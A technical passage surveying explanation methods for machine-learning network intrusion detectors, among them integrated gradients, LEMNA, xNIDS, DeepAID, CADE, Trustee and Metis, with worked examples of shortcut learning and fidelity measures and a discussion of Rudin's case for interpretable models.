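IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

With a baseline of 0 and r = 200, the points on the line are r = 200α. The gradient is 0.01 while α is below 0.5 and 0 after that, so the integral is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Multiplying by 200 gives an attribution of 1, the whole score. Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 points are enough to come within 5 percent of the integral.

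The gradient of 0 is correct, because a few fewer connections would not change the score. The attribution of 1 is how much the connections added to the score, compared with a device that had none.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes the two requirements that motivated the method. Sensitivity means that if an input differs from the baseline in one feature and gets a different score, that feature must have a non-zero attribution. Plain gradients break this rule at r = 200, and *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) notes that earlier gradient methods did not consider it. Implementation invariance means that two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions, however they are built. Like SHAP's numbers, the attributions add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's.

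The 2018 survey also repeats the claim that integrated gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point to published counterexamples to the original claim and prove uniqueness from four different sets of requirements, without changing the formula.

The choice of baseline matters more in practice. For the same device and the same score of 1, a baseline of 50 connections gives an attribution of 0.5, and a baseline of 150 gives 0. Each attribution is correct for its own comparison. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* calls the choice an open research question and mentions a black image as a common baseline for pictures. Network traffic has no obvious equivalent. A flow with every feature at zero has no packets, and the straight line from it to a real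 flow passes through combinations of feature values that may never occur. An ordinary accounts laptop would be a more useful baseline for the analyst, provided the product shows which baseline it used.

Integrated gradients needs internal access because it computes gradients from the network's parameters. A buyer with query access could estimate the gradients by changing one feature at a time, but with 100 features and 50 points on the line between the baseline and the input, this would take at least 5,000 queries per alert. If the product rounds its scores to two decimals, the rounding would also hide many of the small score changes that the estimates rely on. Even with full access, the method does not address interactions between features, as *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges. For example, a high connection rate may matter only when the connections go to many machines.

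### Sequences of instructions and packets

LIME gives each feature a separate weight, which suits sequences badly because one element often means little without its neighbours. Guo and colleagues give the example of a product review, where "not" has no fixed sentiment but "not worth the price" does. Similarly, a byte that marks the start of a function in one part of a program may belong to some other instruction elsewhere. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence in order, can learn the difference. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that LIME's straight line may also miss sharp bends in the model's decision boundary.

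LEMNA, the method that Guo and colleagues propose, starts like LIME by blanking random parts of the input and querying the model. It then fits a mixture of K linear models instead of one:

y = Σₖ πₖ(βₖx + εₖ), with Σⱼ |βₖⱼ − βₖ,ⱼ₋₁| ≤ S for each k

Here πₖ is the weight of the k-th linear model, βₖ holds its coefficients and εₖ is its error. The mixture can approximate a curved boundary with several straight pieces. The fused lasso constraint limits how much the coefficients of neighbouring features can differ, so adjacent bytes tend to appear in the explanation together. LEMNA, which needs only query access, then picks the linear model that fits best around the input and ranks the features by that model's coefficients.

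Guo and colleagues applied LEMNA to networks that find where functions begin in compiled programs. The bytes LEMNA highlighted often matched rules that reverse engineers already use. For example, compilers often insert padding before a function, and the networks seemed to rely on it. This match is encouraging, but it is mainly evidence that the explanations are plausible. Guo and colleagues therefore separately tested how well LEMNA approximated the model, and report that it beat existing methods by a wide margin.

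That advantage did not carry over to network packets. Wei, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *XNIDS* that neighbouring fields in a packet header need not matter equally. For example, the fields for TCP and UDP, two transport protocols, sit side by side, but a packet uses one or the other. They tested six explanation methods on four intrusion detectors, and LEMNA had the worst result on three of them.

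Intrusion detectors also use earlier traffic. The laptop's 212th connection may look exactly like its first and be suspicious only because of the 211 before it. The detector computes its output yₜ = f(xₜ, xₜ₋₁, …, xₜ₋ₖ) from the current packet xₜ and the k packets before it, so an explainer that alters only xₜ misses much of the evidence. Wei and colleagues found that for 26 to 36 percent of anomalies, depending on the dataset, the current input alone held too little information for a meaningful explanation.

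Their system, xNIDS, works in four steps:

1. Find how much history the decision needs. xNIDS gives the detector a limited number of past inputs, doubles the number if the score moves by 0.01 or more, and halves it otherwise. It then tries leaving out individual hosts and protocols to see whether the score holds.
2. Make altered copies of the current and remaining past inputs, with more changes to the recent ones, which usually have more influence.
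3. Put related features into groups, following the detector's own grouping if it is known.
4. Fit a linear model to the detector's scores for the copies, and keep only the features that matter.

The last step minimises

(1/2n)‖y − g‖² + (1 − α)λ Σ √p_q ‖β_q‖₂ + αλ‖β‖₁

where y holds the detector's scores for the n copies, g the linear model's predictions, β_q the coefficients of group q, and p_q the size of that group. The first penalty removes whole groups and the second removes single features. The setting λ controls how strong the penalties are, and α divides them between groups and features.

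### From an explanation to a firewall rule

xNIDS goes further than most explainers and turns the important features into a proposed defensive rule. In one worked example, the explanation lists TCP, the flag that opens a TCP connection, and one source address. Among the relevant packets, 12 share an address, while the most common protocol and port each appear 9 times. Because the address has the highest count, xNIDS attributes the traffic to one host. The features include only one protocol, so it proposes to block that host's suspicious flow and leave its other traffic alone.

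The network's operator can change the proposed scope. A "passive" setting blocks only flows, an "assertive" one keeps the proposed scope, and an "aggressive" one blocks whole hosts. The example uses the aggressive setting, so the final rule drops everything from that address for 600 seconds. xNIDS then writes the rule in the operator's firewall syntax. A whitelist protects critical services from being blocked.

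The rule can still be unsafe when the explanation is faithful. For example, if the accounts laptop is running the new inventory tool, xNIDS may correctly identify what the detector used and still propose cutting the laptop off, even though it is harmless.

Wei and colleagues first tested the explanations by neutralising the features that each method ranked highest. The detectors' accuracy fell faster with xNIDS than with five other methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. The features xNIDS ranked highest also stayed much the same in repeated runs, with an average overlap of 81 to 91 percent, compared with at most 64 percent for LIME, SHAP and LEMNA. They report that over 90 percent of explanations took less than 600 milliseconds. At 600 milliseconds each, explaining the 1,099 alerts in the base-rate example would take about 11 minutes.

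They then tested the rules on five types of attack. On average, the passive setting blocked 74 percent of malicious traffic and 0.32 percent of harmless traffic, while the assertive setting blocked 96 percent and 1.46 percent. If the assertive setting's rates held for the million flows in the base-rate example, the rules would block about 14,600 harmless flows to catch 96 malicious ones. This comparison is probably too harsh, since rules take effect only after an alert and the test traffic contained far more attacks than ordinary network traffic does. Still, operators need to measure the harmless block rate on ordinary traffic before letting such rules run unattended.

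Wei and colleagues also used the explanations to sort false alarms by cause. Some came from harmless traffic on infected hosts. The detector kept flagging all 137,583 of these samples, but narrower rules cut the number blocked from 136,425 to zero. Others came from kinds of harmless traffic missing from the detector's training data, and retraining cut the number blocked from 35,562 to 1,141. After these changes, the passive and assertive settings blocked less than 0.04 percent of harmless traffic. Retraining contributed to this result, and the experiment does not separate its effect from that of the explanations.

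Like LEMNA and xNIDS before it, HiFi-XAI (2026) starts from the criticism that explainers treat dependent features as independent. *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) introduces another successor, EXP-SEC, which aims to explain a detector's alerts in a way that fits analysts' domain knowledge. This could make the output much easier to use than a list of header fields, but an explanation shaped to fit what analysts know risks being plausible without being faithful.

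### Detectors that learn only normal traffic

Some anomaly detectors are trained without examples of attacks. A common design is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then approximately rebuilds the input from them. An autoencoder trained on normal traffic learns its regularities, so it rebuilds normal inputs well and unusual ones badly. The gap between the input and the rebuilt version is the reconstruction error, and the product raises an alert when the error exceeds a threshold. Kitsune, a well-known research detector, calculates over 100 statistics for each packet and passes them to a set of autoencoders.

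The obvious way to explain an autoencoder's alert is to list the features with the largest reconstruction errors, but the feature at the top may not be the one that caused the alert. Suppose a small autoencoder takes two features as input, distinct destinations (d) and connection rate (r), both scaled to run from 0 to 1. In normal traffic, r is always twice d. The network compresses the two into one number, t = (d + 2r)/5, and rebuilds them as t and 2t, which reproduces normal traffic perfectly. Then a fault makes a laptop retry its connections repeatedly, so its connection rate jumps while its number of destinations stays the same.

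| | Destinations | Connection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop before the fault | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Laptop now | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Autoencoder's rebuilt version | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Squared error | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Only the connection rate changed, yet the destinations account for 80 percent of the error. The high rate raised t, and because t determines both rebuilt values, the error spread to a feature whose value was normal. With 100 features and several layers, an analyst could not trace this by eye.

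### Comparing the anomaly with a normal example

Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *DeepAID*, argue that most explainers start from the wrong question for these detectors. A detector that has never seen an attack cannot have learned what one looks like, so it makes little sense to ask why it classified the input as an attack. They ask instead why the input did not count as normal. Their system, DeepAID, searches for a nearby input that the detector accepts, called the reference, and reports the difference. For a table of features, the reference x* solves

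minimise ‖x* − x‖₂ + λ‖x* − x‖₀, subject to E(x*) < t and x* ∈ [0, 1]ᴺ

The first term is the distance from the anomaly x, and the second counts the features that differ. E is the reconstruction error, and t here is the alert threshold. The last condition keeps each of the N scaled features within its valid range.

Solving this exactly is impractical, so DeepAID approximates it. It starts close to the anomaly, follows the gradients towards lower error, keeps the changes that help most and resets the other features to their original values. It repeats this until a short list of differences remains. Computing the gradients requires access to the model's internals.

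In the two-feature example, suppose the threshold is a total squared error of 0.008. Lowering the connection rate from 0.9 to about 0.6 would bring the laptop just within the threshold, and so would raising the destinations from 0.2 to about 0.35. The second change is half the size, so the formula selects it, though DeepAID's approximate search might return either. The second change gives the explanation that the laptop would have looked normal if it had contacted more machines. This is true of the detector, but it again points to the feature that did not change. The detector registers only that the two features are out of proportion, so the analyst has to look at the laptop's earlier traffic to find out which one moved.

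DeepAID also handles system logs, where its output can be easier to read. One kind of log detector predicts each entry from the ones before it and raises an alert when the actual entry was very unlikely. DeepAID first tests whether the problem is in the last entry or the earlier ones. If it is in the last, DeepAID replaces that entry with the one the detector rated most likely, so an analyst can compare the predicted entry with the actual one.

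Wei and colleagues criticise DeepAID's treatment of Kitsune for covering only the neural network, not the software that turns packets into statistics, and for treating those statistics as independent. Both criticisms concern the reference, whose 100 or so statistics may each lie in the valid range even though no stream of packets could produce them all together.

### Counterfactual explanations

DeepAID's reference is a counterfactual explanation, a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. In general, for a detector f that raises an alert at a threshold t, the counterfactual for an input x is

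x′ = argmin D(x, z) over z in A, subject to f(z) < t

where D measures the size of the change and A is the set of inputs that the search may consider. Unlike an attribution, a counterfactual makes a claim that anyone with query access can check by submitting x′ and reading the score. Much depends on A, which many methods define loosely.

Suppose a detector raises an alert when a device opens more than 150 connections in a minute and reaches more than 50 machines. The accounts laptop opened 212 connections to 180 machines. Measured in plain counts, the smallest change that would prevent the alert is to lower the connections to 150 and leave the machines at 180. That traffic is impossible, because 150 connections cannot reach 180 machines. SHAP can also create impossible traffic of this kind.

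If A excludes such cases, the nearest counterfactual becomes 150 connections to 150 machines in a minute. This is possible, but a worm is harmful and the inventory tool is harmless at either speed. The counterfactual shows where the detector's threshold lies, which helps an engineer adjust it but hardly helps an analyst tell the worm from the tool.

The designer must also choose how to scale the features in the distance D. That choice determines whether 30 fewer machines is a smaller change than 62 fewer connections, so a different scale can produce a different explanation of the same alert.

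### Inputs unlike the training data

A counterfactual works only if a modest change would bring the input back across the boundary, and some inputs are too unusual for that. A type of attack that first appeared after the vendor trained its model may differ from everything in the training data in dozens of ways, yet the model may still assign it to a familiar class with high confidence. This is one form of concept drift, the gradual mismatch between a model and the world it monitors.

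Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, built a system to detect such inputs and explain what makes them unfamiliar. CADE runs beside the original classifier and has its own autoencoder, which it trains with labelled examples. For a pair of examples, the training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ[ (1 − y)d² + y · max(0, m − d)² ]

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. In the second, d is the distance between the two examples after compression, y is 0 if they belong to the same class and 1 if they do not, and m is a minimum separation. Examples of the same class therefore form a tight group, away from other classes. CADE treats a new input as drifting if its distance from the centre of every group is unusually large for that group's spread. Its average F1 score was 0.96 across tests on Android malware and network traffic, in which Yang and colleagues left out one malware family or attack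 type at a time.

To explain a drifting input, CADE finds the nearest class and takes the training example closest to that class's centre. It then looks for a small set of features whose values, copied from that example into the input, bring the input much closer to the class. The input does not have to cross the class boundary. Yang and colleagues argue that methods that require this get no useful signal, because the region outside the known classes is vast and changing a few features rarely moves an input back inside.

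For a family of Android malware that bills victims through premium text messages, CADE selected features that included many permissions for reading and sending texts. Copying the selected features cut the distance to the nearest class by 98.8 percent on average, and 97.64 percent of the samples crossed the boundary. The result was much weaker for a type of network attack called infiltration. CADE selected about 16 of 83 features, and copying them cut the distance by 79.9 percent, but only 1.41 percent of the flows crossed the boundary.

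Wei and colleagues cite the 1.41 percent as extremely low fidelity. That is somewhat unfair, because CADE is designed to shorten the distance and did so better than the alternatives, none of which moved more than 0.41 percent of the flows across the boundary. But the figure does matter to an analyst, because nearly every flow still looked unfamiliar after the 16 listed differences were removed, which means the list left out part of the reason. The success on malware is therefore poor evidence of how CADE performs on traffic.

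CADE also explains its own autoencoder, not the product beside it. A flow may be unfamiliar because of features that the product's classifier ignores. CADE then explains accurately why the flow is unfamiliar, but not why the product raised the alert.

### Finding the faulty sensor in a plant

In an industrial control system, an explanation has to show where the anomaly is. A water-treatment plant may have thousands of sensors, which measure levels and flows, and actuators, which open valves and run pumps. If an attacker falsifies a reading, the operators may act on it and cause damage themselves. If an alert doesn't locate the anomaly, engineers may have thousands of devices to check.

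Flaig's *‘Explainable AI’ could protect critical infrastructure from cyber-attacks* describes a University of Bristol prototype that combines two anomaly-detection algorithms with text messages telling the operator which sensor or actuator caused the anomaly. The researchers tested it on data from a water-treatment testbed in Singapore. They used machine learning because hand-written rules cannot cover every state of a large plant. Just 32 on-off sensors have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible combinations (the article mistakenly gives 4.3 million).

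The autoencoder example shows how such a message could mislead an engineer. If the connection rate were replaced by a falsified tank level and the destinations by an accurate flow meter reading, the arithmetic would be the same. The largest error would fall on the flow meter, and the engineer would inspect a working device. The risk is high in a plant because the readings are physically related, so one false value can make several true ones look wrong.

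Flaig reports that the prototype trains and detects faster than other approaches, and that the team is developing a score for how correct people think its explanations are. That score would not reveal the flow-meter error, because a message that names a real device next to the tank would seem reasonable. A stricter measure is possible in a testbed, where the researchers know which device each simulated attack altered and can count how often the message names the right one.

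## Approximating a model with a readable decision tree

An engineer who suspects that a detector has learned a shortcut needs a global explanation. The engineer can train a simple model, called a global surrogate, to imitate the detector on all its traffic, and then read the surrogate. LIME's straight line is also a surrogate, but only near a single input.

A decision tree suits this job because its branches look like the rules engineers already write for firewalls and switches. Researchers were extracting trees from neural networks by 1995. The main obstacle is size, because a tree that copies a complex model closely can have thousands of nodes, while one that fits on a page may copy it badly.

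### How Trustee builds a tree

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, introduced Trustee, which extracts a tree from any model that accepts an input and returns an output. It works as follows:

1. Submit the training data to the model and record its answers. The tree will learn to predict these answers, not the true labels.
2. Draw a random sample of 30 percent, split it into a training part and a test part, and grow a tree on the training part.
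3. Find the test cases where the tree and the model disagree, and add them to the data again with the model's answers, so that later trees see them more often.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 fifty times and keep the tree with the highest fidelity, meaning the one whose outputs match the model's most closely.
5. Prune that tree to the k branches that handle the most inputs. Each branch is one rule, running from the top of the tree to a decision.
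6. Repeat everything from step 2 ten times, and keep the tree that agrees most often with the other nine.

These numbers are suggested starting values, along with k = 10. With them, Trustee grows 500 trees and shows the engineer one.

The last step guards against an unlucky sample. When Jacobs and colleagues skipped it and ran Trustee 50 times on the same model, most trees made nearly the same decisions, but a few agreed with the others only about 80 percent of the time. Pruning matters even more for readability. One tree had 899 nodes before pruning, and cutting it to three branches made it small enough to inspect.

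Trustee prints the tree with the number of inputs that follow each branch. An expert then has to judge whether the rules make sense and the model is sound. If the tree uses only two or three features, the model may be relying on a shortcut, or the problem may be so easy that it never needed machine learning.

### Shortcuts in published models

Jacobs and colleagues examined seven published models whose code and data were public. Every tree had a fidelity of at least 0.99, and they found a flaw or a possible flaw in every model. For three of the models, they describe in detail how they checked the finding on the model itself.

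One model was a neural network that separates VPN traffic, which travels through an encrypted tunnel, from other traffic. It reads the first 784 bytes of each recorded session, and its makers reported nearly perfect accuracy. Trustee's tree tested only three of those bytes, yet it reproduced every decision the network made on the test data. The three bytes reflected a difference in the format of the recordings that had nothing to do with VPNs. The ordinary recordings all began with an Ethernet header, while about 90 percent of the VPN recordings lacked one, so the same byte position could hold different information. Byte 49 held the transport protocol in most VPN recordings, but in recordings with an Ethernet header it was part of a network card's address.

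Jacobs and colleagues then changed the three bytes in the VPN samples to resemble ordinary traffic. By the tree's rules, the network should have misclassified every VPN sample, but its F1 score stayed at 0.955. The score fell to 0.86 when they altered a block of 32 bytes, to 0.73 for the first 64 bytes and to 0.40 for the first 128, which is about as bad as guessing. The network had learned many interchangeable shortcuts, while the tree used three bytes that were enough to separate the classes. The tree therefore revealed the kind of flaw but, despite its perfect fidelity, misidentified what the network depended on.

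Another case concerned Heartbleed, an attack that makes a faulty server send back parts of its memory. A random forest trained on the CICIDS2017 dataset caught every example. The tree approximating it identified the attacks by the size of the server's largest packet, and when the researchers removed that feature, a timing feature worked almost as well. Both features reflected how the dataset's makers had run the attack. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool but different timing, and the forest recognised none of them. The new attacks still had large packets, so the tree's top rule would have caught them. The tree again led the researchers to a real weakness, but it did not correctly predict how the forest would behave.

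The remaining case was an intrusion detector with 4,480 features, each a single bit from a packet header, and an F1 score of 0.999. Its tree relied on the "time to live" field, a counter that drops by one at each router. The attacks in the dataset came from outside the network and the harmless traffic from inside, so the counter separated them. Jacobs and colleagues removed this field and other prominent ones, retraining each time, until only the bits of one optional header field remained. The F1 score was still 0.990. On traffic from a university campus, the F1 score averaged 0.28, and the detector found none of 1,344 denial-of-service flows. The 0.28 is only a rough guide, because an existing intrusion detection system labeled the campus traffic and the attacks there may have been of different kinds from those in the training data. Even so, a detector that had learned to recognize denial-of-service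 attacks should have found some of those flows.

Jacobs and colleagues point out that the seven models are not a fair sample of the field, because most published models cannot be reproduced. They also warn that failing to find a flaw does not prove that a model is sound. In a January 2025 editorial that was not peer reviewed, *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues raised the count to nine models from eight papers, including recent models pretrained on large amounts of traffic. They judged none of them credible and traced every failure to the training data. The team, which largely overlaps with Trustee's, chose the papers through an informal survey and looked for F1 scores close to 1, where shortcuts are likely. The findings are a serious warning about published accuracy figures, but they don't show how many commercial products have the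 same problem.

Later work on encrypted traffic describes similar flaws. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) gives the example of timestamp options in packet headers, which can identify a mobile app in one dataset. Network addresses can also predict the label until the network assigns them dynamically. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) finds that shortcuts in the VPN dataset differ greatly between applications. A small global tree could easily miss some of them because it keeps only the rules that cover the most traffic.

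### Fidelity on rare events

The simplest measure of fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate g and the model f give the same output:

fidelity = (1/n) Σ 1[g(x) = f(x)]

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For attack detection this number can be almost worthless. Suppose a model flags 1 percent of traffic, or 10,000 of 1,000,000 flows. A "tree" with no rules, which never flags anything, agrees with the model 99 percent of the time. The table compares it with a tree that flags 9,000 flows, 6,000 of which the model also flagged.

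| | Tree that never flags | Tree that flags 9,000 flows |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on all traffic | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Share of the model's alerts that the tree reproduces | 0% | 60% |
| Share of the tree's alerts that the model also raised | none raised | 67% |
| F1 on flagged traffic | 0 | 0.63 |

Agreement on all traffic hardly distinguishes a useless surrogate from a moderately good one. In the base-rate example, where the detector flagged 1,099 flows in a million, a tree that never flags anything would agree with the detector on 99.89 percent of flows. A buyer should therefore ask what share of the flows flagged by the detector the tree also flags, and what share of the flows flagged by the tree the detector also flags, with separate figures for each type of attack.

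Trustee measures fidelity to a classifier with F1, but averaging the two classes' F1 scores can hide a tree's failure on flagged traffic. For the tree that never flags traffic, the average weighted by class size is 0.985, the unweighted average is 0.50, and the F1 on flagged traffic alone is 0.

Pruning can hide rare attacks in the same way, because Trustee keeps the branches that handle the most inputs, and nearly all inputs on a real network are harmless. Jacobs and colleagues found that attacks in the CICIDS2017 test data ranged from 3 samples for Heartbleed to 680,000 for one kind of flooding attack, and they balanced the classes before extracting the tree. Without that step, the Heartbleed rule would have been unlikely to stay in a three-branch tree.

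None of these measures would have revealed the flaw in the VPN tree, because the tree matched the network on both classes. Finding it took inputs on which the tree's rules gave a different answer from the network. The two must have disagreed on almost all the altered VPN samples, since the tree rejected every one and the network still classified nearly all of them correctly. Planting a known shortcut in the training data is another way to test a surrogate.

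### Detectors that a tree cannot imitate

Kumar and Thing (2024), in *Evaluating The Explainability of State-of-the-Art Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, applied Trustee and SHAP to four research detectors built around autoencoders. They measured fidelity with R², which suits numerical outputs:

R² = 1 − Σ(f(x) − g(x))² / Σ(f(x) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the detector's average output. A perfect copy scores 1, a surrogate that always predicts the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The Mirai data in the table come from a small network of Internet of Things devices infected with the Mirai malware.

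| Fidelity (R²) | Mirai, full tree | Mirai, pruned with k = 10 | CICIDS2017, full tree | CICIDS2017, pruned with k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| HorusEye | −1.37 | 0.00 | −0.96 | −0.02 |
| ENIDrift | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| HELAD | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Kitsune was the only model whose pruned trees closely matched it on both datasets. Its full tree for Mirai had 133,377 nodes, too many to read, but pruning cut it to 37. For HELAD, a tree of 26,289 nodes did no better than predicting the average. Kumar and Thing suggest that some architectures are too complex for a tree to approximate, and they advise designers to use simpler ones.

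Some of the failures may come from the experiment instead. ENIDrift's full tree for Mirai had only three branches, one for each leaf, so keeping the ten largest should have left it unchanged. Yet the pruned tree had a single leaf, and its fidelity fell to zero. Kitsune's scores on Mirai are also well below the 0.99 that Jacobs and colleagues reported for the same detector and data. The two teams may have trained the tree to imitate different outputs, which could explain the gap because a yes-or-no alert is easier to match than an exact anomaly score.

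Kumar and Thing also tested whether Trustee and SHAP identified the same features. For each of three branches of the tree, they ran SHAP on the traffic in that branch and calculated what share of the branch's features SHAP also ranked highly. The average share was 0.38 for HorusEye, 0.17 for Kitsune and 0 for ENIDrift. They concluded that the two methods conflict for Kitsune and ENIDrift but agree for HorusEye.

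That conclusion is shaky. The three scores listed for Kitsune are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, which average 0.37, about the same as HorusEye's. HorusEye's tree was also such a poor copy of the model that agreement with it means little. Disagreement doesn't prove that either method is wrong, because many of Kitsune's features measure the same traffic over different time windows. A tree can split on one of these features while SHAP assigns the importance to its near-duplicates.

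Kumar and Thing propose that buyers rank detectors by a weighted average of F1 score and fidelity. This would reward detectors for the wrong property, because high fidelity means only that a tree can copy the model's outputs. The VPN classifier, with reported accuracy near 100 percent and a fidelity of 1.00, would top this ranking.

Kumar and Thing got more useful evidence by testing the detectors directly, as Jacobs and colleagues had done with Kitsune. They ran all four on versions of the Mirai attack with lower packet rates. Kitsune's anomaly scores fell sharply, HorusEye's fell less and HELAD's barely changed. The result for ENIDrift was inconclusive. Kitsune was the easiest of the four to imitate with a small tree and the most dependent on the packet rate in its training data.

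### Models that control the network

Other models on a network make decisions instead of raising alerts, such as choosing the quality of a video stream or the route that traffic takes. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents Metis, a system for explaining these models. When a single device decides from what it can observe itself, Metis extracts a decision tree. One example is Pensieve, a neural network that picks the quality of the next piece of a video based on information such as recent bandwidth and how much video the player has in reserve.

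Controllers are harder to imitate than detectors because each decision changes the conditions for the next. If a tree agrees with the network on 99 percent of decisions, and the errors are independent, it has a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of matching the network on 100 decisions in a row. After one disagreement, the tree may face conditions that its training data didn't cover. Metis therefore lets the network take over when the tree deviates, records what the network does from there, and retrains the tree on these new examples.

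Errors also differ in cost. If the player has almost no video in reserve, requesting a large piece will freeze the picture, whereas in ordinary conditions a slightly larger piece makes little difference. Metis selects training examples accordingly, drawing a situation s and the network's action a with probability

p(s, a) ∝ V(s) − min Q(s, a′), with the minimum over all actions a′

V(s) is the total reward expected from situation s if the neural network stays in control, and Q(s, a′) is the total if the next action is a′. The weight of a situation is V(s) minus the lowest Q(s, a′), which is the reward lost by taking the worst action. Suppose V is 10 in two situations, and the worst action has a Q of −20 in one and 8 in the other. The weights are 30 and 2, so the dangerous situation appears 15 times as often in the training data. Metis then prunes the tree, balancing its size against its error.

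Meng and colleagues report that their trees performed within 2 percent of the original networks. The trees also made decisions up to 27 times faster and used as little as 1/156 of the resources, which matters on a phone or a switch. Reading the trees helped the researchers redesign Pensieve's network, which improved viewers' measured quality of experience by 5.1 percent on average.

For a system that plans routes across a whole network, Metis represents each route as a connection that joins all the links the route uses, rather than building a tree. It then calculates which route-and-link pairs matter most to the result. An operator who has to move a route by hand can see which routes are safest to change.

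Jacobs and colleagues also ran Trustee on Pensieve and report a fidelity of 0.99, compared with 0.90 for Metis. Trustee optimises for agreement with Pensieve, while Metis allows disagreement where the choice hardly affects the reward. The Trustee tree is therefore better for studying how Pensieve behaves, though the Metis tree may still be safer to deploy.

Barnard (2025), in *Exploring Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Telecommunication Networks*, studied network slicing, in which an operator leases part of its network to a tenant and a model schedules the tenant's resources. Barnard added explanations to the model and showed how a person could use them to debug it and correct specific misbehaviour.

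### Rudin's case for skipping the black box

Once a Metis tree replaces the neural network, it is an interpretable model rather than a post-hoc explanation. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use such models from the start.

In her view, a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one would make the original model unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and its user cannot know which cases those are. Engineers also have two models to troubleshoot instead of one. The VPN example strengthens her argument, since even a tree that agreed with the model in every test case misrepresented what the network needed.

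Still, an imperfect explanation can be good enough to find a fault. To show that a model is flawed, an engineer needs only one suspicious rule and a test on the model that confirms the problem. Trustee's trees worked well for finding such rules, although they would have been poor evidence that a model was safe. Rudin's objection applies mainly to people who accept an explanation without testing the model it describes.

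Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate, citing a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' accuracy differed by at most 1 percent. Readable results then helped her team correct errors in the data, and the most accurate predictors were simple models with meaningful features. The network examples suggest a similar benefit. If the VPN classifier's makers had trained a small tree on the same recordings, the tree's reliance on three header bytes would probably have led them to the missing Ethernet headers.

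*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the rule that Rudin draws from this: nobody should use a black box for high-stakes decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. It adds that this rule would probably keep black boxes out of nearly all such decisions.

### Testing the argument on network traffic

Some evidence from intrusion detection supports Rudin's claim about accuracy. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms in Network-Based Intrusion Detection System* (2022) attributes the popularity of decision trees in this field to their good accuracy and ease of training. In Tolay's experiment, a single tree had almost the same F1 score as a random forest.

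However, the tree wrongly flagged about four times as many harmless records. At those rates, it would raise about 9,700 false alarms on the harmless flows in the base-rate example, instead of 2,300. This difference looks small on a test set balanced between attacks and harmless traffic, but it could be decisive for a security operations centre. Anyone comparing models for Rudin's purpose should therefore set the number of false alarms to what the analysts can handle, then compare how many attacks each model catches.

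Flawed datasets make the comparison harder still. On the VPN recordings, a tree with three tests matched a neural network, but only because the recordings contained a shortcut. This shows that the benchmark was too easy, but leaves open whether a small tree could recognise VPN traffic in general. When a test set shares the training data's shortcuts, equal scores are weak evidence either way on whether Rudin is right.

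Additive models are another readable option. They give each feature its own curve and add up the results:

g(x) = β₀ + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

An engineer can plot each curve and see, for instance, how the score rises with the connection rate. But a basic additive model cannot represent combinations, such as the high connection rate and many destinations in the SHAP example. It needs an extra term for that pair, which the engineer can still read as a two-dimensional chart. A detector that needs hundreds of such terms would be no easier to follow than a forest.

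Raw packets lack the meaningful features on which Rudin's claim depends. A rule such as "byte 49 is at most 17" is short, but it took investigation to find out what the byte meant, and the meaning differed between the two classes. Engineers can turn packets into features with a clear meaning, but Willinger and colleagues note that for many networking problems even experts disagree about which features to use. Willinger and colleagues accept much of Rudin's reasoning, but would let researchers start with a wider choice of models. Their positions are closer than they seem, because Rudin accepts black boxes as a research tool for finding out what accuracy is possible, and objects to using them to make decisions in practice.

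Jacobs and colleagues go further and say that replacing black boxes with inherently readable models is generally impractical in networking. Their results give this claim limited support, because the study does not compare the black boxes with carefully designed simple models, and much of the accuracy that seemed to justify the black boxes came from shortcuts.

When an office moves or adopts new software, its network traffic changes and the vendor may have to retrain the detector. A review of the old tree doesn't cover the new one. Trees can change a good deal when their training data changes slightly, so the new rules may look unfamiliar even if most decisions stay the same. Because the trees are readable, an engineer can at least compare the two versions. But a product that updates itself daily would need daily reviews, and few teams have the staff for that.

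### What a buyer can do

Rudin's rule puts the burden of proof on the deployer. The deployer of a network product is usually the buyer, who has neither the vendor's training data nor a large collection of labelled attacks, and so cannot show whether a simpler model would do as well. The vendor could run that comparison but has little reason to publish it. Buyers choose among finished products, all of which may be black boxes. The rule could work only if it, or the purchase contract, required the vendor to run the comparison.

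Surrogates do not fully solve this problem either. Kumar and Thing expect vendors to keep their models confidential, so they tested only methods that do not need internal access. Even so, they had to modify the source code of three of the four detectors before Trustee and SHAP would run, which buyers of a commercial product cannot do. They could not use LIME on any of the detectors, because none returned the probabilities that LIME's software requires.

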